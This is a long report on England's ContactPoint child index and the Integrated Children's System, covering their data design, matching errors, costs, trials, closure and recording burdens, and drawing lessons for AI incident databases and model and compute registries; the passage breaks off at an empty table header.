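# What failed state safeguarding databases teach about AI incident reporting and model registries

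## Safeguarding databases, AI incident reports and registries: the basic ideas

A safeguarding database is a set of records that a state keeps to protect people from harm, such as abuse, violence or dangerous weapons. Some hold the names of children whom a doctor or teacher has worried about. Others list guns and their owners, or adults whom the state bars from working with the young. Governments have built many such databases over the past half century, but they later closed several and cut back others, and some went unused by their own staff. Two newer kinds of record have a similar purpose for artificial intelligence (AI): databases of harmful events involving AI systems, and official lists of AI models and the computing power behind them. Their designers must decide what to collect, from whom, and who may read it. Child-protection officials and police forces have already made these decisions,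 sometimes badly.

### Why states build them

Safeguarding databases usually originate in a death. A committee of inquiry compares the records of every agency that dealt with the victim and sees a danger that no single official saw. *Overcoming Behavioural & Cultural Barriers to Multi-agency Information Sharing* (Feinstein, Hyde-Dryden and colleagues, 2023) traces the English pattern back to the inquiry into the killing of Maria Colwell by her stepfather in 1973. Each service had interpreted its own facts using its own limited picture of the family, and so underestimated the risk. Formal procedures followed, including case conferences and a register of children at risk. At a later inquiry, into the death of Victoria Climbié, a police specialist said that "different people have different slices of information" about vulnerable children, as The Independent reported in *Climbie*. If that is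 the problem, putting the information in one place looks like the obvious remedy. ContactPoint, England's index of every child, grew out of the Climbié inquiry.

The same reasoning appears well outside child protection. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 described failures of intelligence and organisation. Its findings led to two new central bodies and to changes in how agencies share information, according to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026). The reasoning is still common in Britain, where an inquiry into the murder of three girls in Southport by a 17-year-old reported in April 2026 that essential information was "repeatedly lost, diluted or poorly managed across agencies", according to Social Care Today's *Inquiry finds council and agencies failed Southport victims* (2026). The inquiry's second phase should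 consider which single agency or structure ought to record and monitor children who pose a high risk of serious harm, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Southport inquiry finds fundamental failure by any organisation or multi agency arrangement*. The UK government has announced that England is piloting a single identifier for children and adding a legal duty to share safeguarding information.

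The evidence for better information sharing is thinner than its popularity suggests. Feinstein and colleagues looked for studies showing that it had reduced child deaths and found none, and much of the research they did find came from small projects in single local authorities. This doesn't prove that better sharing has no effect, because child killings are rare enough that even a real improvement would be hard to detect. But hindsight also makes the case for blaming poor information sharing look stronger than it is. An inquiry works back from a child who died to the warning signs, while a social worker starts with a long list of families with similar signs, nearly all of whom no inquiry will ever examine.

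Sometimes the agencies already had the facts. Before the Southport murders, police had answered five calls to the attacker's home, and officials had referred him three times to Prevent, the counter-terrorism programme, and several times to a multi-agency safeguarding hub, which is itself a way of pooling information, according to a UK government statement to Parliament. In New Zealand, the law already let agencies share what they knew about Malachi, a child whose death prompted official reviews, but they did not do so proactively, according to Aroturuki Tamariki's *Critical gap 3*. Critics have also disputed the Climbié diagnosis. The scholar Nigel Parton argued that the failure lay in how information was managed, not in how it was shared, as Iriss' *Information sharing and recording* relates. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A management solution to keeping children safe* described the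 inquiry's recommendations as likely to be ineffective or harmful. If these critics are right, a central database addresses only part of the problem.

### Index, case record, register

"Database" covers at least three quite different designs.

A pointer index shows who holds information about a case, but the information stays with them. For example, a school nurse who looks up a child finds telephone numbers for a social worker and a speech therapist, but not the reasons they became involved. She has to ring them to learn more.

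A case record holds notes of visits, assessments, decisions and the reasons for those decisions. A social worker who takes over a family's case can read what her predecessor saw.

A register lists people or objects of a certain kind, with a few fixed facts about each. For example, a police officer can enter a rifle's serial number in a firearms register and get the owner's name.

Real systems mix these designs, but each goes wrong in a different way. An index takes little work to fill, but it still reveals sensitive information, such as the fact that a child is known to a psychiatric clinic. A case record takes professionals hours to write, and a leak from it does far more damage. A blank result from a register is hard to interpret. If a search for the rifle's serial number finds nothing, the officer cannot tell whether the gun is new to the country or its owner never filled in the form.

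### Recording events and recording what exists

Some databases record things that persist, such as a child, a family or a rifle, while an incident database records events. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps both kinds of record. Makers of medical devices register their premises and list their products. A separate FDA system, MAUDE, collects reports of adverse events, which cover the product, what happened, how the patient fared and who is reporting. If a pump gives a patient too much of a drug, the nurse's report goes into MAUDE, and the pump's entry in the product list doesn't change.

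Each kind of record is less useful alone. Fifty reports about one type of pump are alarming if hospitals own a hundred of them, but much less so if they own a hundred thousand. To turn a count of events into a rate, an analyst needs to know the exposure, meaning how much people use the product. A register does not always include that figure, but it at least lists what there is to count.

AI governance has borrowed both forms. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, as when a chatbot suggests a dangerous dose and a patient takes it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when a pharmacist spots the dose and refuses to dispense it. Definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes them. *Defining AI Incidents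 and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the intergovernmental OECD, reserves "incident" for actual harm and puts near misses under "hazards". Laws tend to define narrower categories, as California's SB 53 does for the most capable models.

The choice of definition matters because near misses are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A database that accepted only harmful events would exclude most of those reports. Counting incidents is also a problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model is one incident or thousands. Child-protection staff may misspell a child's name, but they don't have to decide what counts as one child.

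An AI incident database collects reports of such events. Some databases rely on volunteers or the press. The monitor described in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, for example, draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Other databases depend on companies that are legally required to report.

A model registry, or model register, is an official list of AI models or systems, with information that their developers or deployers must file. McKernon and colleagues propose one for the most advanced models. Before releasing a model, developers would have to report its size, training data, security measures and any test results.

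A compute registry is an official record of large training runs, data centres or advanced AI chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a chip performs). For example, a thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in total. Lawmakers use thresholds in FLOP to decide which developers a rule covers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, regard thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and mention the number of users as another possible measure. Compute is at best a rough guide to the harm a model might do, because it measures the effort that went into making the model.

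### From event to action

These records can protect people only if problems are reported and someone acts on the reports. The reporter, who may be a person or an organisation, has to notice a problem, decide to report it and enter the facts correctly. The user, meaning a person who looks up information in order to act on it, then has to check the record, understand it and act. The operator is the body that runs the database and is accountable for it.

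Suppose 1,000 children are in danger and each step succeeds 80% of the time. The numbers are invented.

| Step | One way it fails | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A sleeve hides the bruise | 800 |
| Decide to report | The teacher fears a complaint from the parents | 640 |
| Enter the facts correctly | A misspelt surname creates a second file | 512 |
| Look | The duty officer has no time to log in | 410 |
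| Understand | "Known to services" sounds reassuring | 328 |
| Act | No social worker is free to visit | 262 |

Only about 26% of cases get through all six steps (0.8<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.26), so about three-quarters of the children get no help, even though no single step looks scandalous. The multiplication holds even if the steps influence one another, as long as each percentage refers only to cases that passed the earlier steps.

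A computer system mainly improves two of these steps, entering and looking. If both were perfect and the other four stayed at 80%, the share of cases that end in action would rise from 26% to 41%. That is a real gain, but much smaller than ministers tend to promise. One bad step can also undo good work on the others. If five steps succeed 95% of the time and one succeeds 20% of the time, only 15% of cases end in action.

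Several reporters can compensate for one another's lapses. If three people each have a 51% chance of noticing, reporting and correctly entering the same case, and their lapses are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%, and the share of cases acted on rises to 45%. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the US aviation regulator's databases. One central system supplied most of the reports, and at least ten others contributed. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because three teachers at the same school may all be afraid of the same head teacher.

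Broader reporting criteria can lead staff to find fewer real cases, because they have time to read only so many entries. Suppose staff can read 2,000 entries a year. Under a strict rule, reporters file 2,000 entries, of which 600 are real cases, and staff read them all. Under a rule to report every worry, reporters file 10,000, of which 900 are real. If staff pick 2,000 of these at random, they will find only about 180 real cases, fewer than a third as many as before, even though the database holds more. Sensible sorting would reduce this problem, but Bommasani and colleagues report that over-inclusive criteria have caused similar trouble in other fields. They advise starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later.

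In AI, the "act" step has more stages than a home visit. A report is followed by investigation, analysis, a change to the system or the rules, and a check that the change worked. Wei and Heim consider this part of the process immature. Noticing incidents is also unreliable. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

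### Five questions, and three ways to fail

To find the weak step in a particular system, it helps to ask who trusts it, whether its data are accurate, who is allowed to see them, how far the system's scope grows, and what it costs and who bears the cost.

Whether people report incidents depends on whether they trust the system. Wei and Heim find that a main reason individuals stay silent is fear of being identified and then facing reprisals or damage to their reputation. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law protected their reports from use in court. The people recorded in a database also have to trust it, because a family that fears the database may avoid the clinic.

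Accurate data depend on clear definitions as well as careful entry. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a European Commission form asks for the "end date" of an AI incident without defining the term. One company could honestly enter the day it fixed the system, and another the day the harm stopped.

If too few people can open a record, it is of little use to a nurse who needs it at night, but if hundreds of thousands can, someone who should not see it eventually will. Scope creep, the growth of a database's coverage, contents or purposes beyond what first justified it, makes this tension worse because people who accepted the original terms end up subject to different ones. McKernon and colleagues want a model registry to hold only the information its stated purposes require, though this limit is harder to maintain after a disaster than to propose.

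The work of filing and reviewing reports often matters more than the purchase price of the software. Reporters spend time on reports that usually benefit somebody else. Reviewing the reports also costs money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate of billions of dollars over ten years for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to administer and review mandatory incident reports.

A database described as "failed" may have been abandoned, cut back or underused. A government abandons a database when it shuts the system down or ends the duty to supply it with data. It cuts a database back when it keeps the system running with fewer people, fewer facts or fewer purposes. A database is underused when its budget and legal basis remain intact but reporters do not fill it or users do not consult it. Underuse is the easiest of the three to miss, because no minister announces it and the number of entries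 may keep rising. Abandonment is public, but it is a political act, and a new government can close a database that was working or keep one that was not.

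## ContactPoint: England's index of every child, closed in 2010

ContactPoint was a pointer index covering England's roughly 11 million children. A nurse or teacher worried about a child could look up which other professionals were involved with that child. The Labour government launched it in January 2009, and its coalition successor switched it off on 6 August 2010. For more than half of those nineteen months it had few users and incomplete data, so it is hard to say whether it would have worked.

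### From one death to a national index

Victoria Climbié came to England from Ivory Coast in 1999 with her great-aunt, who had promised her parents a better life for her. She died on 25 February 2000, aged eight, with 128 injuries. A court convicted her great-aunt, and the man they lived with, of murder. *The Victoria Climbié Inquiry* (Laming, 2003) found that three housing authorities, four social services departments, two police child protection teams, two hospitals and a specialist children's centre had all dealt with her. These services knew hardly more about her at the end than at the beginning.

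Lord Laming attributed the failure mostly to "widespread organisational malaise" rather than to the lack of an index, and wrote that Victoria "was not hidden away". The inquiry's barrister listed 12 occasions when services could have stepped in, and on some of them a manager needed only to open the case file. The idea of a database came from a seminar on a different problem, which was that services lose track of children when families move house or arrive from abroad. Laming liked the idea but worried about privacy. In recommendation 17 of 108, he asked the government to "actively explore the benefit" of a database of all children under 16, starting with a feasibility study and then a pilot.

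Terri Dowty of the charity Action on Rights for Children said the proposals predated the inquiry and came from an existing programme to put government services online, according to Community Care, a magazine for social workers. She cited a Cabinet Office report published 18 months before the government announced the proposals in September 2003. That would be spring 2002, after the inquiry had opened but before Laming reported. The date doesn't fit her claim that the proposals came before the inquiry, but Laming may well have supplied a justification for something officials already wanted.

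Parliament authorised the database in section 12 of the Children Act 2004. Regulations in force from August 2007 set out what it could hold and which organisations had to supply information, as infed's *Contactpoint* explains. Two months later the tax authority lost two discs containing 25 million child benefit records. Ministers delayed the launch and asked the accountancy firm Deloitte to review security.

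Deloitte's *ContactPoint Data Security Review* (2008) found no significant weakness in how the project team was handling children's data during development. Deloitte was more concerned about the councils and charities that would connect later, because they would largely certify their own security. It called this a significant risk, and its limited tests at a few councils had already found problems. It recommended independent checks before the riskier organisations connected, but accepted that these could add substantially to the work of running the system.

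Critics preferred to quote another line from the review, that risk "can only be managed, not eliminated". That is true of every computer system, not specific to ContactPoint, but critics had little else to quote. The government expected parents to trust it with every child's address, yet it published only the executive summary of its security review and resisted requests for the full report until after the 2010 election, according to The Register's *Confidential report reveals ContactPoint security fears* (2010).

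### What a record held

The Department for Children, Schools and Families described ContactPoint's contents in its 2009 report, *ContactPoint Lessons Learned from the Early Adopter Phase*.

| Information | Ordinary record | Shielded record |
|---|---|---|
| Name, date of birth, gender, identifying number | Yes | Yes |
| Home address | Yes | No |
| Contact details for parents or carers | Yes | No |
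| School and GP practice | Yes | No |
| Other services, such as a health visitor or social worker | Yes | No |
| Whether a Common Assessment exists (a standard form on what help a child needs) | Yes | No |
| Contact details for sexual health, mental health or substance abuse services | Only with explicit consent | No |
| Case notes, assessments, medical data, exam results | No | No |

Social workers kept their case notes in a separate set of local systems, the Integrated Children's System. If a family or young person agreed to list a sensitive service on ContactPoint, users would normally see only that an unspecified sensitive service was involved. Only three kinds of service were in that category, so a user could have guessed which one fairly easily. Young people told the Office of the Children's Commissioner that they would be reluctant to use such services if ContactPoint recorded it.

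Users needed a criminal record check, training and an employer that had passed accreditation. To pass, an organisation had to show that it had policies and procedures governing how its staff would use the system. This took about eight weeks on average, even with good support from a personnel department. Computer systems that fed data into ContactPoint needed two further checks. First, the software had to be shown to work with ContactPoint. Then each organisation using it had to prove that its own data would arrive correctly and securely.

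Users also had to give a reason for opening a record, and the system kept an audit trail of who had viewed which records. Such a trail can help catch a snooper afterwards and may deter others. But it can't undo the disclosure of an address, and a false reason can be hard to distinguish from a true one.

Shielding hid the addresses of people who could be in serious danger if they were found, such as a mother and child who had fled a violent father. Councils decided case by case. From late January 2009, months before ordinary users logged on, two trained people in every council could shield records. The Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust's *Database State* (2009), a survey of 46 government databases by Ross Anderson, Ian Brown, Dowty and colleagues, pointed out that many councils were unsure how to do this. They knew which children were on the child protection register, but had no easy way to find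 the children of soldiers or celebrities.

### Matching the wrong children, and missing the right ones

The department filled the index from national birth, benefits, school census and NHS records. Software had to decide which entries belonged to the same child, and it could mistakenly combine two children's entries or list one child twice.

Suppose the index holds a shielded record for Katherine Smith, and the school census sends an entry for Katie Smith at a new address. If the matching rule is too strict, the software treats Katie as a different girl and creates a second, unshielded record that shows where she lives. If the rule is too loose, the software joins records that should stay separate, such as those for one child before and after adoption. Someone who knows the birth name could then find the adoptive family. Loosening the rule reduces the first kind of error but increases the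 second.

Both kinds of problem appeared within weeks of the launch. According to Kobie's *ContactPoint child database 'paused' over security*, the department stopped updating the data in March 2009 because updates risked creating unmatched records for shielded children and because the system had linked some identities. The department later confirmed that these links included children's identities before and after adoption, and that the index also held a small number of duplicate records. It refined the matching, corrected faults in the source data and began reloading at the end of October. It did not publish an error rate. In an index of 11 million children, an error rate of one in a thousand would affect 11,000 of them, and the most serious errors affect families who are hiding from someone.

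Linking names could also protect a child. A contact centre supervisor described a mother who had used different names for her child with different agencies. Between them, two areas had recorded the child under five identities, so neither had seen enough to be seriously concerned. ContactPoint had grouped most of the names together, and the supervisor's team concluded that this was one child. A rule strict enough never to link an adopted child's two names might well have missed this case.

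### What the 2009 trial measured

The first users worked for 20 "early adopter" organisations: 18 councils in north-west England and two charities, Barnardo's and Kids. Between May and October 2009 the councils trained 550 practitioners and Barnardo's trained 250. The department gathered opinions through interviews, focus groups and questionnaires.

Its headline result was that over 75% of practitioners believed ContactPoint would be helpful in their future work. About 85 of 112 respondents, a group equivalent to 14% of the people trained, gave a score of 4 or 5 out of 5. On a second question, 77% of 113 respondents said they were likely to use it. The respondents had just taken a course and were predicting their own behaviour, and the department surveying them was also promoting the system. The published results included no comparison with staff who lacked access and no measure of any effect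 on children.

Practitioners' stories are more informative. An accident and emergency nurse treated a runaway boy who had lied about his address, and used ContactPoint to find his real contact details. A school attendance service located eight pupils who had been missing from education for over a year. These are real benefits, though the department chose which stories to print. They also show that people were using the children's records, which held a name, address, date of birth, GP practice and, for pupils at state schools, the school. The contact details of social workers and health visitors were supposed to come from local systems, but the department had suspended loading data from them.

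So the trial mostly tested a national address book of children, with addresses that had not been updated for months. ContactPoint was built so that professionals would act differently once they could see who else was involved with a child, but the trial barely tested whether they would.

Connecting the local systems was slow. By the end of October 2009, 25 software products had passed the first stage of accreditation, but only four of England's 152 councils were ready to send data. Social workers had foreseen the difficulty in 2003, when front-line staff told Community Care that Laming's proposal was a great idea but asked who would enter the data. Automatic feeds were a sensible answer, since they would save staff from typing everything twice. But each feed needed checking, and Deloitte had given good reasons for checking carefully. Careful checks made the connections safer but delayed the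 information users needed.

### The cost per child and the arithmetic of misuse

The government expected ContactPoint to cost £224 million to set up and £41 million a year to run. For 11 million children, that is about £20 per child to set up and £3.70 per child a year to run.

Later sources give totals higher than £224 million. Community Care called ContactPoint a £235 million system on the day it closed, and in 2012 the schools minister Lord Hill told the House of Lords that the government had spent about £244 million. Neither figure came with a breakdown. Most likely, £224 million was the original budget for building the system, and the later totals include some of the cost of running and closing it. The £20 million gap between the lowest and highest figures is about half a year's running costs.

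The department estimated that the system would save practitioners at least five million hours a year. Spread over the 390,000 users it eventually expected, that is about 15 minutes each per week, which doesn't seem unreasonable for people who spend so much time trying to reach one another by phone. The running cost works out at about £8 for each hour saved. On that estimate, ContactPoint could have justified its running cost through saved time alone, even if it prevented no injuries. But the trial did not test the five-million-hour forecast.

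The number of users was also the main security problem. Earlier plans assumed at least 330,000. Nobody knows how many would have misused their access, but 0.1% would have been 330 people, such as an estranged father who works in a school or a clerk who looks up a neighbour's children. If each had looked up ten children a year, they would have improperly opened 3,300 records a year, and any of these incidents could have become a newspaper story. *Database State* reported that three government departments alone were already disciplining or sacking one civil servant every working day for breaches involving personal data.

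Most such lookups would be made out of curiosity and do little damage. The dangerous ones would involve families in hiding. Shielding hid their addresses, but only if the council knew they were in hiding and the software did not create a second, unshielded record. The matching faults were therefore more serious than their small number suggests.

### How many children needed an index?

The most serious objection to ContactPoint was that England did not need to record every child to help some of them. Critics made several versions of this argument, some better than others.

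The Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British research group, examined the government's plans for children's databases in a 2006 report for the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator. The foundation said in its press release, *IT systems designed to protect kids will put them at risk instead* (2006), that the programme could put children at greater risk by diverting resources and sidelining parents. According to Pinsent Masons' *Childrens database could damage children warns FIPR*, the foundation's chairman, Ross Anderson, said that social workers would have to examine nearly a hundred times more children than before, and that some of those in real danger would come to harm because attention had gone elsewhere. This is a persuasive warning about asking professionals to report and assess every minor worry, but it applies less well to ContactPoint itself. An index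 entry for a healthy child with a school and a doctor requires no action from a social worker, though somebody has to keep it accurate, which the early adopters found demanding.

*Database State* went further and rated ContactPoint red, meaning "almost certainly illegal" under human rights or data protection law, as it did 11 of the 46 databases it assessed. It cited the lack of an effective opt-out, the way the index complemented the planned national identity register, and security designed "as an afterthought". The last criticism is hard to reconcile with Deloitte's finding that security was ingrained in the project's staffing, policies and design. The government called the survey methodologically flawed, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. The rating was the opinion of well-informed critics, not a court ruling, and it wasn't independent of the 2006 report, because the foundation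 had produced both.

Tim Loughton, the Conservative minister who closed ContactPoint, justified the closure by saying that more than 90% of the 11 million children would never come into contact with children's services. The previous government had said that three to four million children, or 27% to 36% of the total, needed support from specialist services at any one time.

The two politicians were probably counting different things, each choosing the definition that suited their side's case. "Children's services" usually means a council's social care department, while "specialist services" could include speech therapists, mental health clinics and help with special educational needs. Labour was also counting children who needed support, whether or not they were getting it. If the two were counting the same thing, at least one was badly wrong, because the number of children who ever need a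 service can't be smaller than the number who need it today, and Loughton's figure allows for at most 1.1 million over a whole childhood.

The choice changes the apparent value of the system. The running cost comes to about £37 a year for each child who might benefit if there are 1.1 million of them, and £10 to £14 if there are three or four million. Neither figure counts the children an index would help most, those involved with two or more services that don't know about each other. Even on Labour's figures, at least seven million children in the index would need no specialist help at any given moment.

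In 2003 the civil rights group Liberty asked why the government could not list only children who were at risk or already in contact with local services. But this compromise would have required officials to know in advance which children to list.

### The defence, and Munro's narrower question

Laming still supported ContactPoint in 2009, saying it would reduce the risk of children going unnoticed when someone had concerns about them. Baroness Hughes, who had helped to set it up as a Labour minister, gave the fullest defence in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2012). She described a social worker who receives a referral from a school and has only the school's number and the family's address. The social worker can't call a meeting of everyone involved because she doesn't know whom to invite. Hughes said that local arrangements had been "variable at best" for decades, and regretted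 that ContactPoint had never had the chance to prove itself.

Her example shows a real gap, and the department's 2009 survey of 6,000 practitioners supports her. More than three-fifths said that information about who else was working with a child was not usually readily available, and more than a fifth said they never managed to find it. She was less convincing when she called ContactPoint "a database of professionals" that revealed nothing about the child. It held the child's address and school, and listing a social worker in a record reveals something about the family. In the trial, users had almost nothing except the details about children.

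When Loughton announced the closure, he accepted that professionals needed a quick way to find out whether someone elsewhere had worked with a vulnerable child. He promised to explore a smaller "signposting" service, and the government asked Eileen Munro, a professor who was already reviewing child protection, to consider it. In her report, *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (2011), she found the arguments "finely balanced" and saw no compelling case for a national system at that point.

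Ministers later cited this conclusion when they repealed the ContactPoint regulations, but Munro had answered a narrower question, about an index showing only whether a child was, or had been, in care or the subject of a child protection plan. Agencies draw up these plans when they think a child is at risk of significant harm. Her doubts were partly specific to that information. Of the children whose deaths or serious injuries led to official case reviews in 2007–09, 72% had never been the subject of a plan. A doctor who searched for such a child and found nothing might feel reassured and do no more.

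That figure supports a broad index over a narrow one. If nearly three-quarters of the worst cases fall outside the official list of children at risk, a database limited to that list will miss most of them. ContactPoint would have had a record for many of those children, although a record showing only a school and a GP could be just as falsely reassuring. A child who had recently arrived from abroad, attended no school and had no doctor could still be missing from all four national sources. Victoria Climbié had been in England for less than a year when she died.

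Munro's other evidence counts against any separate index, whatever its size. Health staff told her that checking an additional system took time and that people would rarely do it. Some professionals preferred to phone a social worker, because they would learn the background to a case as well as its status. Their main complaint was the long wait for an answer. She recommended that councils run a better 24-hour phone service, which would be cheaper than a national database and would let callers ask questions. But a phone service would not help much with Hughes's problem if the council answering the call did not know of the child.

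*Database State* thanks Munro for her help, so she was not a complete outsider to the dispute. Her phrase "finely balanced" is more striking for that reason, since an ally of the critics might have been expected to dismiss the idea outright.

### Why it closed

ContactPoint closed because the government changed. Both coalition parties had promised in their manifestos to scrap it, while Labour had begun extending it to the rest of England. In June 2010 the education department said it would keep the database running until it had settled on an alternative (Puffett, 2010, *Report highlights 'residual' security risks with ContactPoint database*). Five weeks later, ministers decided not to wait for one. They switched the database off nine months before Munro reported, so her findings cannot have been the reason.

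Technical failure is a weaker explanation for the closure. The matching faults were dangerous and the local connections were badly behind schedule, but the department had restarted the data updates nine months before the closure. In his statement to Parliament, Loughton (2010) objected that it was "disproportionate and unjustifiable" to hold records on every child and open them to large numbers of people. He also raised security concerns in a radio interview, but a database with perfect software would still have covered every child.

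The objection that ContactPoint was disproportionate was reasonable, though unproven. A government that records every child in the country ought to be able to show how children benefit, and after six years and more than £200 million the evidence consisted of 112 questionnaires and a collection of anecdotes. That was a better reason to stop expanding the database than to destroy it, because the staged launch had created a useful experiment. Practitioners in 18 councils had access months before those elsewhere, so officials could have paused the rollout at that stage and compared the two groups. Child deaths would have been too rare to compare, but officials could have measured, for example, how long it took a social worker to find everyone involved with a child and how often that changed what happened next. Instead the government planned to destroy the data within two months of the switch-off,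 according to Brown, who co-wrote *Database State*.

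## The Integrated Children's System: what detailed recording cost social workers

The Integrated Children's System (ICS), which held the case notes that ContactPoint left out, had nearly the opposite fault. It required so much detail that staff left large parts of it blank.

Under the Integrated Children's System (ICS), central government set the stages of a case, from referral through assessment and planning to review. It specified the information to collect at each stage and issued model forms, called exemplars. Each council in England and Wales then bought or built its own software to match. Officials first proposed the system in 2000, after an inquiry into the abuse of children in care, and wanted it in general use by January 2007. They hoped for more consistent assessments, easier information sharing between agencies and better statistics.

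Compulsory fields and deadlines caused most of the trouble. A social worker had to tick the compulsory boxes before she could move on in the software. A council had one day to decide what to do about a referral and seven days to finish an initial assessment, which included seeing the child.

### One referral, step by step

In *The Chiasmus of Design*, Wastell, White and Broadhurst describe what staff did under these rules. From 2007 their team spent about 240 days observing 15 assessment teams in five councils, and also ran interviews and focus groups. Suppose a neighbour anonymously rings one of these councils about a boy and his two sisters. The researchers found every shortcut below, though not necessarily all in one case.

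Administrators took the calls, and one told the researchers that she might fill five or six pages during a run of calls and then struggle to read her own writing. Team leaders had until the next day to decide what to do about each contact. One described facing 50 contacts in her inbox and admitted that she was more likely to close cases when she had to clear them by evening. Busy teams used rules of thumb to get through their contacts. They routinely treated anonymous calls as malicious, and closed cases about children over 13 on the grounds that children of that age must be quite resilient.

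If a neighbour's call was accepted as a referral, social workers had seven days to complete an initial assessment. In one council, a traffic-light display showed them how much time was left. The deadline stayed the same during school holidays or when a health visitor was off sick. One manager pointed out to a social worker that she could answer yes if a teacher had seen the child, because the form asked only whether he had "been seen".

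The social worker then had to fill in a form that typically ran to ten pages, with more than 20 free-text boxes on subjects such as "self-care skills". Each child in the family needed a separate form. After a single visit, she had little to write in most of the boxes. Staff in all five councils had independently started completing the beginning and end of the form and skipping the middle, which they called "front and backing". One social worker wrote sentences about "the children" that would suit every sibling's form. The system locked each entry after 24 hours, and staff rarely bothered to fix unclear wording after that because corrections needed special permission.

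Some workarounds were good for families. A team might log an assessment as complete to meet the target but keep the case open while it gathered more information. The child then got a more careful assessment, although the statistic the government received was false.

Wastell and colleagues call their own tone polemical and took their examples mainly from teams under pressure. Teams with fewer referrals and more staff relied less on risky shortcuts. The study identified conditions that make mistakes likely but did not count the children harmed as a result. In *When policy o'erleaps itself*, White, Wastell and colleagues (2010) blamed the disruption on an attempt to micro-manage social work through rigid performance targets and a centrally prescribed model of practice.

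### An early warning from the pilots

An evaluation the government had paid for had already given it reason to worry. *The Integrated Children's System* (Bell, Shaw and colleagues, 2007) studied four pilot councils between 2004 and 2006. Two of them never really got the system working in that time, and the evaluators concluded that ICS had not yet been shown to be fit for purpose. They finished their report in May 2007, after the target date for national use, and the government had still not published it eleven months later, according to Digital Health's *Integrated children's system failed to prove itself* (2008). Shaw, Bell and colleagues published an academic version, *An exemplary scheme?*, in 2009.

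The evaluators gave the completed forms rough ratings for completeness and quality, judging 34% good, 30% intermediate and 36% poor. Only a quarter contained clear analysis, and 47% contained none. The date of a referral might be reliable, but the reason for it was often missing. Staff routinely answered a question only when the computer required it. The ratings show that a detailed national form had not produced good records, though they don't show that the old paper files were any better.

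Two-thirds of the social workers who responded thought ICS was an advance on paper, so they weren't simply hostile to computers. Bell, quoted in Community Care, said that they liked its security and the readability of its records. Yet half rated it "worse than useless" for user-friendliness. People who had used it for longer were no more positive than newcomers, which suggests that these weren't only teething troubles.

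### Why compulsory boxes can make records worse

Software can check that a box is filled in and that the entry met its deadline, but not whether the entry is true or will help the next reader. If managers judge staff by those checks, staff will put their effort into passing them. In the case of the neighbour's call, the manager's chart would show that the assessment was finished on time and the child was seen. The manager would have to read the file to learn that it was a teacher who saw the child and that the middle of the form was empty.

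One team manager compared each assessment with the original referral, looking for repeated patterns of concern. These patterns mattered because, when Wastell and colleagues reviewed open cases, they often found that a family had been through several initial assessments, each more serious than the last, before getting help.

Separate boxes also break up a family's story. One council's form had different headings for employment, housing and economic circumstances. If a father lost his job, the family fell behind with the rent, and they moved in with an uncle who drank, these would look like three moderate problems on the form, and the reader might never see that one led to the next.

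The rule of one form per child made copying almost unavoidable. One social worker described a meeting about a family of nine children, for which everyone had to read nine core assessments (the longer kind that follows an initial assessment). Bell and colleagues found that a core assessment took 48 hours to complete on average. Nine done separately would take more than 430 hours, or nearly twelve working weeks. Nobody would spend that long, because much of the work for siblings overlaps, but social workers still had to include the shared parts on every form.

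A more basic reason for bad data is that the person entering it gets little out of it. A social worker who has just visited a family remembers what she saw, so her notes will mostly help other people, such as the colleague who inherits the case next year or an official compiling national figures. Writing them takes an hour of her time, and she will probably never hear whether they were useful, but her manager will know at once if she misses the deadline. In the pilots, staff rated ICS most highly as a convenient way of keeping practical details, presumably because they needed those details themselves.

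Good records could help others greatly, but that was little comfort to the people who had typed them. One intake team said such records saved a lot of time when a child came back to the council's attention, because staff no longer had to ring every team that had known the family.

### How much time went on recording

By 2009 many people accepted that children's social workers spent 80% of their time on paperwork or at computers. Baginsky, Moriarty and colleagues (2010), in *Social Workers' Workload Survey*, traced this figure to a magazine article and to an estimate based on observation and staff self-reports. For better evidence, they collected week-long diaries in spring 2009 from 1,153 social workers, 63% of them in council children's departments, who recorded their main activity in each half hour.

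The social workers spent 22% of their time on recording and 26% in direct contact with clients, or about eight and ten hours of a 37-hour week. The rest went on other casework, dealing with other agencies, meetings, training and lunch. The true burden may have been somewhat heavier, because some employers picked teams to take part that were not short of staff.

People with electronic systems spent 23% of their time recording, compared with 18% for people without them. This gap overstates the effect of electronic systems, because nearly half of the people without them worked for private or voluntary organisations, where staff did less recording anyway. Within children's departments the figures were 22% and 20%, a difference of about 45 minutes a week. Only 59 people in those departments had no electronic system. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of ICS, because people working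 on paper might have had equally long forms.

Social workers spent a minority of their time with families even before ICS. In a 1972 study that Baginsky and colleagues cite, social workers working with children spent 28% of their time on contact, using a broader definition that included telephone interviews and conversations with relatives. Social workers spent roughly 15% of their time dictating and writing records. So recording had probably grown, but contact with families had changed much less than the 80% figure implied.

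Even so, when the survey asked staff in children's departments which one change would most improve their working lives, the most common answer was to abandon ICS. Eight hours a week is a long time to work on forms that, by many accounts, neither families nor other agencies could understand.

Holmes, McDermid and colleagues (2009), in *How Social Workers Spend Their Time*, tried to compare the periods before and after ICS. They asked focus groups how much time it took each month to look after a child in a straightforward foster placement. Each round involved a different set of six councils. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the rows above.

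| | 2001–02, before ICS | 2007–08, after ICS |
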